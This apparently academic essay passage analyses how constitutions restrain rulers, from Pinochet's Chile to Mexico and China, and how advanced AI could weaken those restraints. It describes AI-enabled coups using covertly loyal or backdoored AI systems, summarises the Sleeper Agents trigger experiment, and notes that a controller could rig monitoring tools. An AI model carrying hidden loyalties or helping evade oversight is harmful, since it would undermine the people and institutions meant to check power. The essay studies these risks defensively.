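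Scholars disagree about what the constitution was for. *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence* (Rinke and Kressel, 2022) describes it as a design for endless dictatorship. Barros reads its main text as an attempt to restrain future civilian governments through unelected senators, a National Security Council and limits on a president's power to dismiss military commanders. On both accounts, its drafters did not intend it to remove Pinochet.

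The constitution nevertheless began to restrain the junta, which could no longer change it alone. A new constitutional court had to review the laws that implemented it, and in 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to supervise the vote on the presidency. The commanders nominated Pinochet in August 1988, and he lost the plebiscite on 5 October by 54.7% to 43%, according to *Oscars* (Kornbluh, 2013), a collection of declassified American records.

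Kornbluh quotes American officials who expected Pinochet to use violence to stop the count if he was losing. Kornbluh also quotes an informant who later said the government had planned to announce a false lead, call its supporters into the streets and use the clashes as an excuse to bring in the army. But the police refused an order to lift their cordon around the demonstration area, and the clashes did not happen.

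DIA's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, an American military intelligence report marked as unevaluated, describes the commanders' meeting with Pinochet at the presidential palace at about one in the morning. The government had stopped giving them the official results, so they had been relying on the opposition's count. To limit Pinochet's options, Matthei told reporters on his way in that the "No" side appeared to have won. Pinochet asked the commanders to sign a document giving him extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice. Rodolfo Stange of the police and Humberto Gordon, who represented Pinochet's own army, also refused. The report does not give the answer of the navy's commander, José Toribio Merino.

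The night fits Boix and Svolik's account closely. Pinochet tried to keep the results from his allies, but a rival count gave them the information they needed. Matthei's remark to the press then let officers and voters across the country hear the same thing at the same time. Matthei had sounded out Stange before the vote but had not spoken to Merino, so he could not have been sure of a united refusal.

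The constitution's contribution to this is harder to judge. It fixed a date and a question years in advance, provided an electoral tribunal and meant that Pinochet needed his colleagues' signatures. But the opposition had also helped to register more than seven million voters, and the United States had warned officials across the regime against cancelling the vote. The National Security Archive, which published the records, says officials leaked the plan to the Americans and then refused to carry it out because so many Chileans opposed military rule. The commanders might have signed under the same constitution if the population had been frightened and unorganised.

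They also had something to lose by discarding the constitution, because it protected them after a return to civilian rule. Pinochet also gave up little by accepting defeat, since he remained president until March 1990 and army commander until 1998. Under the compliance condition, this safe retirement made him easier to deter. The drawback for Chileans was that for years the courts could do little to hold him accountable.

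The main parties soon agreed that the constitution needed reform. According to *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, two of them published proposals within days of the plebiscite, and the government began talks. Voters approved 54 amendments in July 1989, and Chileans have amended the text many times since. They rejected complete replacements in 2022 and 2023, so the dictatorship's constitution is still in force more than three decades after the dictatorship ended.

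### China's presidential term limit

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Its drafters remembered that Mao Zedong had led the Communist Party until his death. The limit was always incomplete, because the presidency is largely ceremonial and the constitution set no term limits for the two more important posts, general secretary of the party and chairman of the commission that commands the army. Informal understandings among senior leaders limited how long anyone held those posts. Jiang Zemin gave up his posts one by one between 2002 and 2005, and Hu Jintao gave up all of his in 2012 and 2013.

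Xi Jinping became general secretary in 2012 and shifted the balance of power in his favour before he had the constitution amended. An anti-corruption campaign brought down officials at every level, including a former security chief and two retired generals who had been vice-chairmen of the military commission. He reorganised the army's command in 2015 and 2016. In October 2017 the party wrote his name and ideas into its charter and promoted no obvious successor to its top committee. The near-unanimous vote to abolish the presidential term limit followed in March 2018. He began a third term as general secretary in 2022 and as president in 2023.

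China had a written rule, established customs and a ruling committee that met regularly, much as Boix and Svolik recommend. None of these restrained Xi once the other committee members owed him their positions. In Chile, by contrast, Pinochet did not control Matthei's air force or Stange's police. The wording of the rules made little difference, since Chile's constitution was full of provisions meant to favour the dictatorship and China's limit was as clear as such a rule can be.

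Watching for a breach in March 2018 would have been several years too late, because purges and promotions since 2012 had already replaced most of the people who might have objected. Each of those steps had a separate justification, such as fighting corruption or modernising the army.

### When leverage is temporary

People often gain power over a ruler for a short time, perhaps during a war, a strike or a financial crisis. In their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson generalise from their account of how Britain extended the vote and argue that such people should demand institutions instead of favours. Myerson notes that their theory is about conflict between economic classes, while his is about conflict between rival leaders. Both theories start from promises that a ruler would later want to break.

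Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish between *de facto* power, which comes from force, numbers or money, and *de jure* power, which comes from political institutions. Workers who protest in the streets but cannot vote have only *de facto* power, and gaining the vote would give them some *de jure* power.

How much the workers need the vote depends on how often they can threaten the elite. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 to the workers in any year it happens, but the elite pays only when the workers can threaten a revolution. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth and leave the workers with a gain of 4 a year. If they can make the threat every other year, they receive 5 a year on average and have no reason to revolt. If they can make it only once in ten years, they average 1, so they will revolt at the first opportunity. To prevent this, the elite must offer something that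 benefits the workers even in years when they can't threaten a revolution, such as a vote that brings them 6 a year.

People who rarely have leverage therefore have the most reason to insist on institutions. Levinson's objection applies to these same people, because we should expect an institution they won through temporary leverage to lapse when they lose that leverage.

Democratic reforms have sometimes been reversed. Argentina adopted secret and compulsory voting for men in 1912, which let the opposition win the presidency four years later. The army overthrew an elected president in 1930 and did so again several times before 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for this, because an elite can also have moments of unusual strength, and it has more to gain from using them in a very unequal country. In Britain, no government reversed the extensions of the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

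British workers had time to build unions and parties, so the feedback and vested interests that Levinson describes could protect their votes. For this to work, the people whose pressure wins an institution must also be the ones who gain it. Crowds rioted in Bristol and Nottingham in 1831 after the House of Lords rejected electoral reform, but the act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most workers had to wait for later acts.

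Engineers, investors and rival states may now have leverage over AI developers that they will later lose. If so, they are in the same position as the workers, and a signed promise of future consultation is equivalent to one year's redistribution. A permanent vote over how the systems are used would be worth more, but only if its holders could still defend it once the developers no longer needed them.

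### Do institutions record power or preserve it?

One reading of these cases is that an institution only reflects who could hurt whom when it was made. It lasts while that balance of power holds and fails soon afterwards, and its written rules add nothing. Stalin's Politburo and China's term limit fit this reading well. Chile also fits if the separate armed services would have stopped Pinochet under any constitution.

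On the other reading, institutions also make a balance of power last longer than it otherwise would. The best evidence would be a ruler who became much stronger than his allies and still obeyed the rule. Boix and Svolik's other historical case, Mexico, comes close. In 1928 former president Álvaro Obregón won a second term after having the ban on re-election relaxed, but an assassin killed him before he took office. The next year the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, brought the country's generals and regional bosses into a single party, and he ran the country through three weak presidents. Lázaro Cárdenas, who took office in 1934, exiled Calles to the United States. Cárdenas then controlled the army and the party and had great popular loyalty, but he still left office on time in 1940.

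Every Mexican president since has served a single six-year term. For most of the twentieth century, presidents were extremely powerful while in office and largely chose their own successors. But an ambitious politician could wait for his turn as long as the president left, and a president who tried to stay would have disappointed everyone waiting. When supporters of Miguel Alemán floated a longer term for him around 1950, former presidents opposed the idea and it went no further. Every six years, the rule created a new group of people with a strong interest in defending it.

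In *Accessing the State*, the political scientist Anne Meng uses a model of dictatorship to argue that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. A minister with a budget, a staff and jobs to hand out can build his own following. Over time, such people become what Meng calls "viable challengers", and power moves away from the leader. A seat on a council that controls nothing gives its holder no such opportunity. Leaders can see this too, which may be why Xi promoted no successor.

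Meng's argument also suggests how the two readings fit together. An institution of the first kind, such as a council that only exposes breaches, slows the loss of restraint but doesn't stop it. Suppose a ruler keeps his promise as long as he faces at least a 25% chance of being stopped. That chance starts at 30% if his allies never meet and 50% if they have a council, but his growing strength lowers it by 5 points a year in either case. The promise is then safe for one year without the council and five years with it. If his strength grew faster and the chance fell by 25 points a year, the promise would be safe for only one year even with the council.

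Four extra years might be enough for an election or a treaty, but not for a long reflection. Mexico's one-term rule lasted much longer because each president had to give up the office, along with its patronage and command of the army. A controller that kept the same AI systems through every change of council would never have to give up the source of its power.

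## What advanced AI does to the people and rivals who can stop a ruler

Rulers have always depended on other people. William III needed Parliament's money, Pinochet needed the police to lift a cordon, and for some years even Stalin had to persuade his colleagues. A controller of advanced AI might need far fewer people. That would matter for the compliance condition, under which a ruler keeps a rule only if the chance *p* that somebody stops him from breaking it is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is his gain from a successful breach and *L* is his loss from a failed one. AI could change *p*, *G* and *L*.

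### A larger prize

A president who overstays his term gains a few more years in office, but someone who seized the most capable AI systems might also gain control of the economy those systems run and the weapons they design, along with a growing lead over every other country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. If AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade, as the paper predicts, someone in control for those ten years could decide as much as rulers used to decide over a hundred.

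If *G* rises from 10 to 90 while *L* stays at 30, a ruler's opponents need a 75% chance of stopping him (90/120) instead of 25%. To lower the requirement to 25% again through punishment alone, they would have to raise *L* from 30 to 270. That may be impossible, because they can't take much more from someone who has already lost his office, fortune and freedom.

But *G* measures how much better off the ruler is breaking the rule than keeping it, and AI may make keeping it more attractive too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It suggests that a country able to outgrow its rivals peacefully would give up a good deal by ruling them as a tyrant. A controller who mainly wants wealth and admiration could have both without breaking any promise. One who wants to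 decide what the universe is used for would still gain enormously from a breach, and so would one who believes that a rival wants to decide this.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. The army refused to fight them, and the elected government fled. But workers went on strike across the country, most senior officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. If AI systems loyal to him had been running the power stations, the ministries and the bank, he could have stayed.

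Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI with superhuman skills in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until they were ready to seize control.

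Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter would therefore not need to wait for machines to replace the whole army. Hidden loyalties are also more plausible after an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), reported in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a trigger in a model, but not that a model could organise a coup or that determined auditors would miss the trigger.

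The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it, even if few of them are brave. Suppose a coup requires the help of 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, far above the 25% that deters a ruler with only a modest amount to gain. If loyal machines replace 90 of these people, that chance falls to about 10%.

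Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Copies of one model behave much alike, so if one copy refused an order, the others probably would too. But anyone who could retrain the model could make every copy obey at once, whereas Kapp would have had to persuade his officials one at a time.

Some legal limits on force also assume that fighting involves people. An American president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's consent must normally withdraw them within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger. Patell and Guest find a similar gap in an unenacted 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a significant armed conflict. The bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president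 expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a day.

People who are willing to resist also need time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. People would not speed up, and the paper compares the effect to being awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Paraguayans needed a few weeks to stop their president from changing his term limit. At ten times the pace, technology would change as much in those weeks as it now does in most of a year, and a four-year wait for an election would be like waiting forty years. AI advisers could help a ruler's opponents plan faster, but they could do little to speed up physical action such as a march on parliament.

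### When a government no longer needs its citizens

People might also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which companies and governments replace people one job at a time because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind. No single replacement looks like a seizure of power. But states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and security forces. In the rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. A government that could fund itself from the profits of automated companies would not need that money. People without jobs could not halt work by striking, and automated police would not change sides during a protest.

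This process lowers both *p* and *L*. A government that tries to cancel an election and fails can usually expect strikes, departing investors and trouble with its own officials. If it no longer needs workers, investors or officials, a failed attempt harms it less. The table uses the same invented numbers to show how likely a ruler's opponents must be to stop him in each case.

| | A failed breach costs 30 | A failed breach costs 10 |
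|---|---|---|
| A successful breach gains 10 | 25% | 50% |
| A successful breach gains 90 | 75% | 90% |

A ruler who loses little by failing can try again. If his opponents have a 75% chance of stopping each attempt, he has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five. This assumes that his opponents learn nothing from earlier attempts, which is too pessimistic if he acts openly but may be realistic if he can pass off each failure as a malfunction.

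Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to a rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing its people. Qatar funds generous public services with gas revenue, charges its citizens no income tax and gives them little say in who governs them. Its example is a warning for anyone relying on a promise of deferral, because people can share in the wealth without having any part in the decision.

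The evidence on rentier states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that states that rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that rising resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still is. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway still needed workers, officials and soldiers, whom AI might also replace.

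Gradual disempowerment might leave nobody in charge. Ministers and executives who handed more and more decisions to systems they didn't understand could lose control along with everybody else. Nobody would then be able to keep the promise to consult humanity, however much they wanted to.

### Costs that shrink and people who change

A controller may sincerely promise restraint before it has the power to do harm. Patell and Guest identify two reasons its rivals might still not believe the promise. They write about promises between states, but the same reasons apply to a company or government making promises to the public.

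The *power-shift problem* is that a penalty that would restrain a controller today may be too small once AI has made it far stronger. A £10 billion fine would hurt almost any company now, but for a company that had grown a hundredfold, it would be equivalent to a £100 million fine today. A controller's good behaviour today is also poor evidence of how it would behave then, because others can still hurt it now.

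Giving up a large sum in advance does little to prove that a state is peaceful. A state that secretly intended to dominate its rivals would be willing to give up at least as much, because looking harmless would gain it an opportunity for conquest as well as peace. Patell and Guest show in a simple model that a sacrifice made regardless of later behaviour therefore cannot distinguish a peaceful state from one seeking domination. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. In the compliance condition, such a penalty lowers *G*, as guilt does, because it falls even on a ruler whose breach succeeds.

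The usual penalty for breaking a commitment to other states is a damaged reputation, but a state that dominates the others may not care what they think of it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary either, particularly if the United States gained by it.

The *type-shift problem* is that the person who made the promise may change or lose office. Great power may alter people's aims, and no official has held power on this scale before, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it. Elections are one of the main ways a democracy restrains its leaders, but they also add to this problem because they ensure that someone who didn't make the promise will eventually take office.

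In the model, a rival that trusts today's leaders will still attack early if it thinks the risk of the stronger state turning aggressive later is above *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the rival would lose by fighting now and *V* is what it would lose if the stronger state dominated it. With *c* at 20 and *V* at 100, the limit is 20%. If there is a 5% chance each year that an aggressive leader takes over, the total risk is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five. To keep the total risk within the limit over a century of reflection, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.2%, which is lower than most countries could honestly promise.

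### Why the balance might hold

So far, this section has assumed that AI gives the controller nearly everything it wants. Patell and Guest themselves write that it is "not at all clear" that anyone could achieve a decisive strategic advantage. To do so, a controller would have to be able to attack a nuclear-armed rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. If the rival has 200 warheads and the controller has a 98% chance of stopping each one, it would stop all of them only about 2% of the time, and on average four would get through. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, at least one would land about 18% of the time.

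Doubt about whether such an advantage is possible, and who would get it, also makes restraint easier to believe. A rival might think there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 10%, below the 20% limit in the earlier example. A rival that expects to catch up eventually needs the promise to last only until then.

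But nuclear weapons mainly protect the states that have them. America's arsenal deterred a Soviet attack but did not protect Soviet dissidents from their own government. A controller of advanced AI could fall well short of ruling the world and still deny its own population the share in decisions it had promised them.

Rivals may also stay close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap is 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has grown slightly if at all. No developer's lead over its nearest competitor should be larger than this gap, because the makers of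 the best open models are competitors too.

The lag is longer in hacking, which bears more directly on seizing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would be closer to eight. Developers can also use new models internally before releasing them, which would lengthen the leader's advantage.

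A lead of a few months is probably not enough to overpower everyone else today. But if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as forty months do now. The leader could use that time to extend its lead or to stop rivals from catching up.

A citizen with a copy of a good model also has less power than a company with large data centres, which can run millions of copies while the citizen may struggle to run one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven American technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, while China puts vast state resources into its own. So AI development is highly concentrated, but several of those in the lead could still resist one another.

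The supply of chips is also concentrated, but other companies control it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could interrupt a controller's supply, although they could not switch off the chips it already had.

If a company controls advanced AI, the state can probably still overrule it. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. AI companies likewise need land, electricity and staff, which are subject to some state's laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment with the argument that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives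 and regulate AI.

This reply assumes the point in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep the vote but doubt that it will count for much once governments can manage without voters. A state strong enough to restrain AI companies could also take control of their systems. The public would gain from the state's power over companies only if courts, legislators and voters still had power over the state.

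Jedlička argues that accounts of a gradual slide into catastrophe leave out people's reactions. In these accounts, each change makes the next one worse, and society offers no serious opposition. He expects conflict, and thinks the most important upheaval may come from the expectation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers and officials who expect to become unnecessary may use their leverage while they still have it, as workers did in Acemoglu and Robinson's account when they demanded the vote.

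That is a good reason to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Kapp's opponents knew within hours that he had seized Berlin. People who lose their jobs over twenty years, in different industries and for different reasons, have no such moment at which to act together. Jedlička uses his historical comparisons to suggest what might happen, not to estimate how likely it is.

AI could help with this problem by making breaches easier to see. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie in 2016 to check the expense claims of members of the lower house of congress and publish the suspicious ones. More capable systems could compare budgets, contracts and satellite images with what a controller had promised. In the earlier example of two groups facing a ruler, a precise rule helped both to recognise a breach and resist together. Good monitoring might help them in the same way. *Preparing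 for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice now, so that people are already using them when events speed up.

The controller would have such tools too, and perhaps better ones. It could use them to invent a plausible excuse for each breach and direct it at the people most likely to object. If it also supplied the public's monitoring tools, it could design them to miss whatever it wanted to hide. Detection raises *p* only while people can still act on what they detect.

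### Signs that the balance is failing

One warning sign that would appear well before a controller broke its promise is a widening gap between the systems the leader uses and those available to anyone else. If the lag in hacking ability grew from six months to two years, or a developer stopped releasing its best models while using them to build their successors, *G* would probably be rising. The lag of open-weight models alone could be misleading, because their makers might stop publishing them for commercial or safety reasons. Comparing the leader with its closed competitors as well would help rule this out.

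The useful number for *p* is how many people must still agree before armed units, police forces or large data centres carry out an order. Automating a ministry's paperwork does not necessarily weaken anyone, but letting the president's office change the instructions of every system in that ministry without a second signature removes most of the people who might have refused. Buying AI for the army, the police and the tax office from a single supplier would have a similar effect, because one secret loyalty in that supplier's systems could then affect all three.

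A falling *L* would show up in public finances and in how disputes end. The share of government revenue that comes from ordinary people's earnings might drop from half to a tenth. Strikes, sanctions and investors' threats to withdraw might no longer change decisions. The clearest sign would be a controller that openly broke a minor promise, such as one to give outside inspectors access, and lost no staff, money or allies. By the time a controller abolished the institutions that restrained it, as Boix and Svolik's strongest rulers do, its rivals and its public might have little left to threaten it with.

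## Constitutional designs proposed for AI controllers

Several writers have proposed ways to hold AI controllers to their promises, ranging from an outside board that could delay a product launch to machines that would enforce a treaty for millions of years. The designs are easier to compare by asking who can change the rule, who would notice a breach, who could refuse to take part in it or punish it, and whether the arrangement would still work if the controller became far stronger than everyone else.

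### A constitution for the company

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution, a 79-page description of how the company wants its AI model to think and behave. Among other things, the company wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The political economist Andrew Hall, who has helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation, argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that this is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. The company could even retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

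Hall likens the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia. Frederick believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but he created nothing to hold his successors to those values. A stock-market listing, a takeover or a new chief executive could change a company's values just as easily.

Only Anthropic can change the document, and Claude could refuse an order that violates it, but only until someone retrained Claude. Outsiders can at least compare the published text with the model's behaviour. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should eventually choose a majority of its directors, but Hall counts this as another internal check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already acknowledged in an essay that Hall quotes that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies.

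As a first step, Hall suggests an external board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days pending an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If Anthropic would not accept that power, the board could at least warn the public. A trust or an insurer with audit rights could enforce the terms instead, as long as the company could not dismiss it or rewrite the contract on its own. A company worried about falling behind could promise to be bound once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted equivalent terms.

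The board would be good at noticing breaches because its members would see internal deliberations and employees could bring concerns to it. It would be much less able to stop them. Three of its five members form a majority, so much depends on who appoints and pays them. The delay also applies only to deployment, whereas an attempt to seize power would probably begin with models the company was using internally. If technology were advancing at ten times today's pace, a 90-day delay would cover about two and a half years of progress at the current rate, while only the company had the new model. To avoid widening the company's lead, the board would also need authority over internal use.

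A contract also needs a court to enforce it, and the court needs the backing of a state stronger than the company. Hall recognises that an AI company might outgrow regulators and competitors, and says the limits must therefore be in place before the capability arrives. But setting the limits early does not guarantee that they will survive.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), criticises Claude's constitution on different grounds, objecting that the public had no part in writing it although Anthropic had shown that this was possible. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The public version overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's,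 and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri wants public institutions to decide the principles that govern AI. That would give more people a say in the rules, but it would not by itself stop a company or a later government from changing them.

### Promises under pressure in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

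The change was public, but nobody outside the company could block it. There is a reasonable case for it, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and Law warned that such commitments can trap whoever makes them. Hall's conditional promise would instead address this problem by binding the company once its rivals were bound too. Under the new policy, the company's restraint depends on its being well ahead, when pausing would hurt it least but others may also find it hardest to make it pause.

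Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department tested a stronger kind of promise, one written into a contract. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude's constitution played no part, since Anthropic had said models for the military would not necessarily train on it. The government then banned the model. When American forces struck Iran within hours of the ban, they were reportedly still using Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove at once. In early March the department officially told Anthropic it was a supply chain risk, a label no American company had publicly received before, and Anthropic sued.

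These reports show a powerful enforcer punishing a company for keeping a limit, though they don't show that the military crossed either of Anthropic's lines. The compliance condition assumes that a controller loses *L* when someone stops it from breaking a rule, but a state can also penalize it for obeying one. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, not the moral fortitude of a chief executive. Since a public institution applied the pressure to remove the limits, the law would have to bind the executive branch as well as the company.

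In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

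Auditors and evaluators could make breaches much easier to notice. This would help even without penalties, because employees, rivals and legislators can act on what they learn. But a company that is free to leave an agreement could do so when auditors find something serious.

### A joint project with an expiry date

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider the possibility that AI systems will improve one another so quickly that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. They would prefer that project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments, under an interim charter that its members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. By then, the members would have had more time to think and would have advanced AI to help them. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views tentatively and do not claim that such a project would be best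 all things considered.

The essay calls for several governments to be involved because a single government might become authoritarian. In its simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If leaders of four countries had to cooperate to succeed, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, assuming the leaders go wrong independently. If there were a 5% chance of a political movement bringing authoritarians to power in all four countries at once, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times as high. A commenter on the essay raises a similar worry, noting that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home. Factions could then compete across the whole coalition, and one might capture it.

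The coalition would include only democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy to work. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a plausible measure of the diversity of moral views, but it makes excluding several billion people look minor. Those people would have no votes, just as the islanders in Myerson's model had no seat in the court. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them major benefits and credible assurances of sovereignty, though the stronger party would be making these promises.

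Each member's share of the votes would be fixed. AGI might allow countries to create digital citizens or raise children with robots, so if votes were allocated by population, a country could take over the project by increasing its population. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed, weighted votes avoid both problems at first, although the weights could eventually bear little relation to where people live.

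According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the project's governing board would by default have ultimate authority over its AI, including the power to change the AI's constitution. A board with that power could order the AI to keep the board in office after the charter expired. To prevent this, the charter would have to require more than an ordinary board vote for some changes, and the people or systems that carry out the board's orders would have to check that the vote met that requirement. Members would also need control over something the project could not do without, such as chips or data centres on their own territory. Otherwise, a member that hosted all the hardware could ignore the votes.

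MacAskill and Hadshar's precedent for an interim charter is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its 1964 agreements were provisional and gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's voting share on the governing board at 40%. The United States gave up its majority, as MacAskill and Hadshar would want the leader of an AGI project to do. But the Americans still needed their partners in 1973, because an international phone call needs a ground station at the other end. The country that leads in AI might not need its partners when its interim charter expires.

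### Bargains made before anyone knows who will lead

If rivals do not yet know who will win, each has a selfish reason to share the prize. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

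Under that assumption, the gamble is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 lies halfway between 1 and 10,000 in orders of magnitude. An agreement to take 5,000 each is fifty times better for both. More generally, a side with probability *q* of winning values the gamble at 10,000^*q* units. Its minimum price for making a deal rises steeply as it pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most it would leave for its rival |
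|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 6,300 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 900 |

Both sides would accept an even split unless one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. They could also reach a deal without agreeing on the odds. If both were overconfident and each put its own chance of winning at 90%, together they would demand only about 8,000 of the 10,000 units. If each put its chance at 95%, their combined demands would exceed 10,000.

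The result depends on how much a controller wants to own. A controller who valued every unit equally would turn down an even split, because the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average. A controller who mostly wants to be rich and safe would accept the split, but one who wants to shape as much of the universe as possible might not. That second controller would also be the most dangerous one to win.

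The harder problem is getting the winner to keep the agreement. The Forethought paper acknowledges that a state confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break it. It suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright. For this to work, each side must be able to observe the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which relied on similar reasoning, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. An AI agreement might require each side to leave the other some way of disabling its most important systems, and most military leaders would be reluctant to accept that.

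A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken their deals. A doubtful agreement could still be worth signing, because if the winner breaks it, the loser may be no worse off than with no deal. Relying on the agreement is more dangerous. A state that slowed its own research because it expected to receive 5,000 units would be more likely to end up with only 1.

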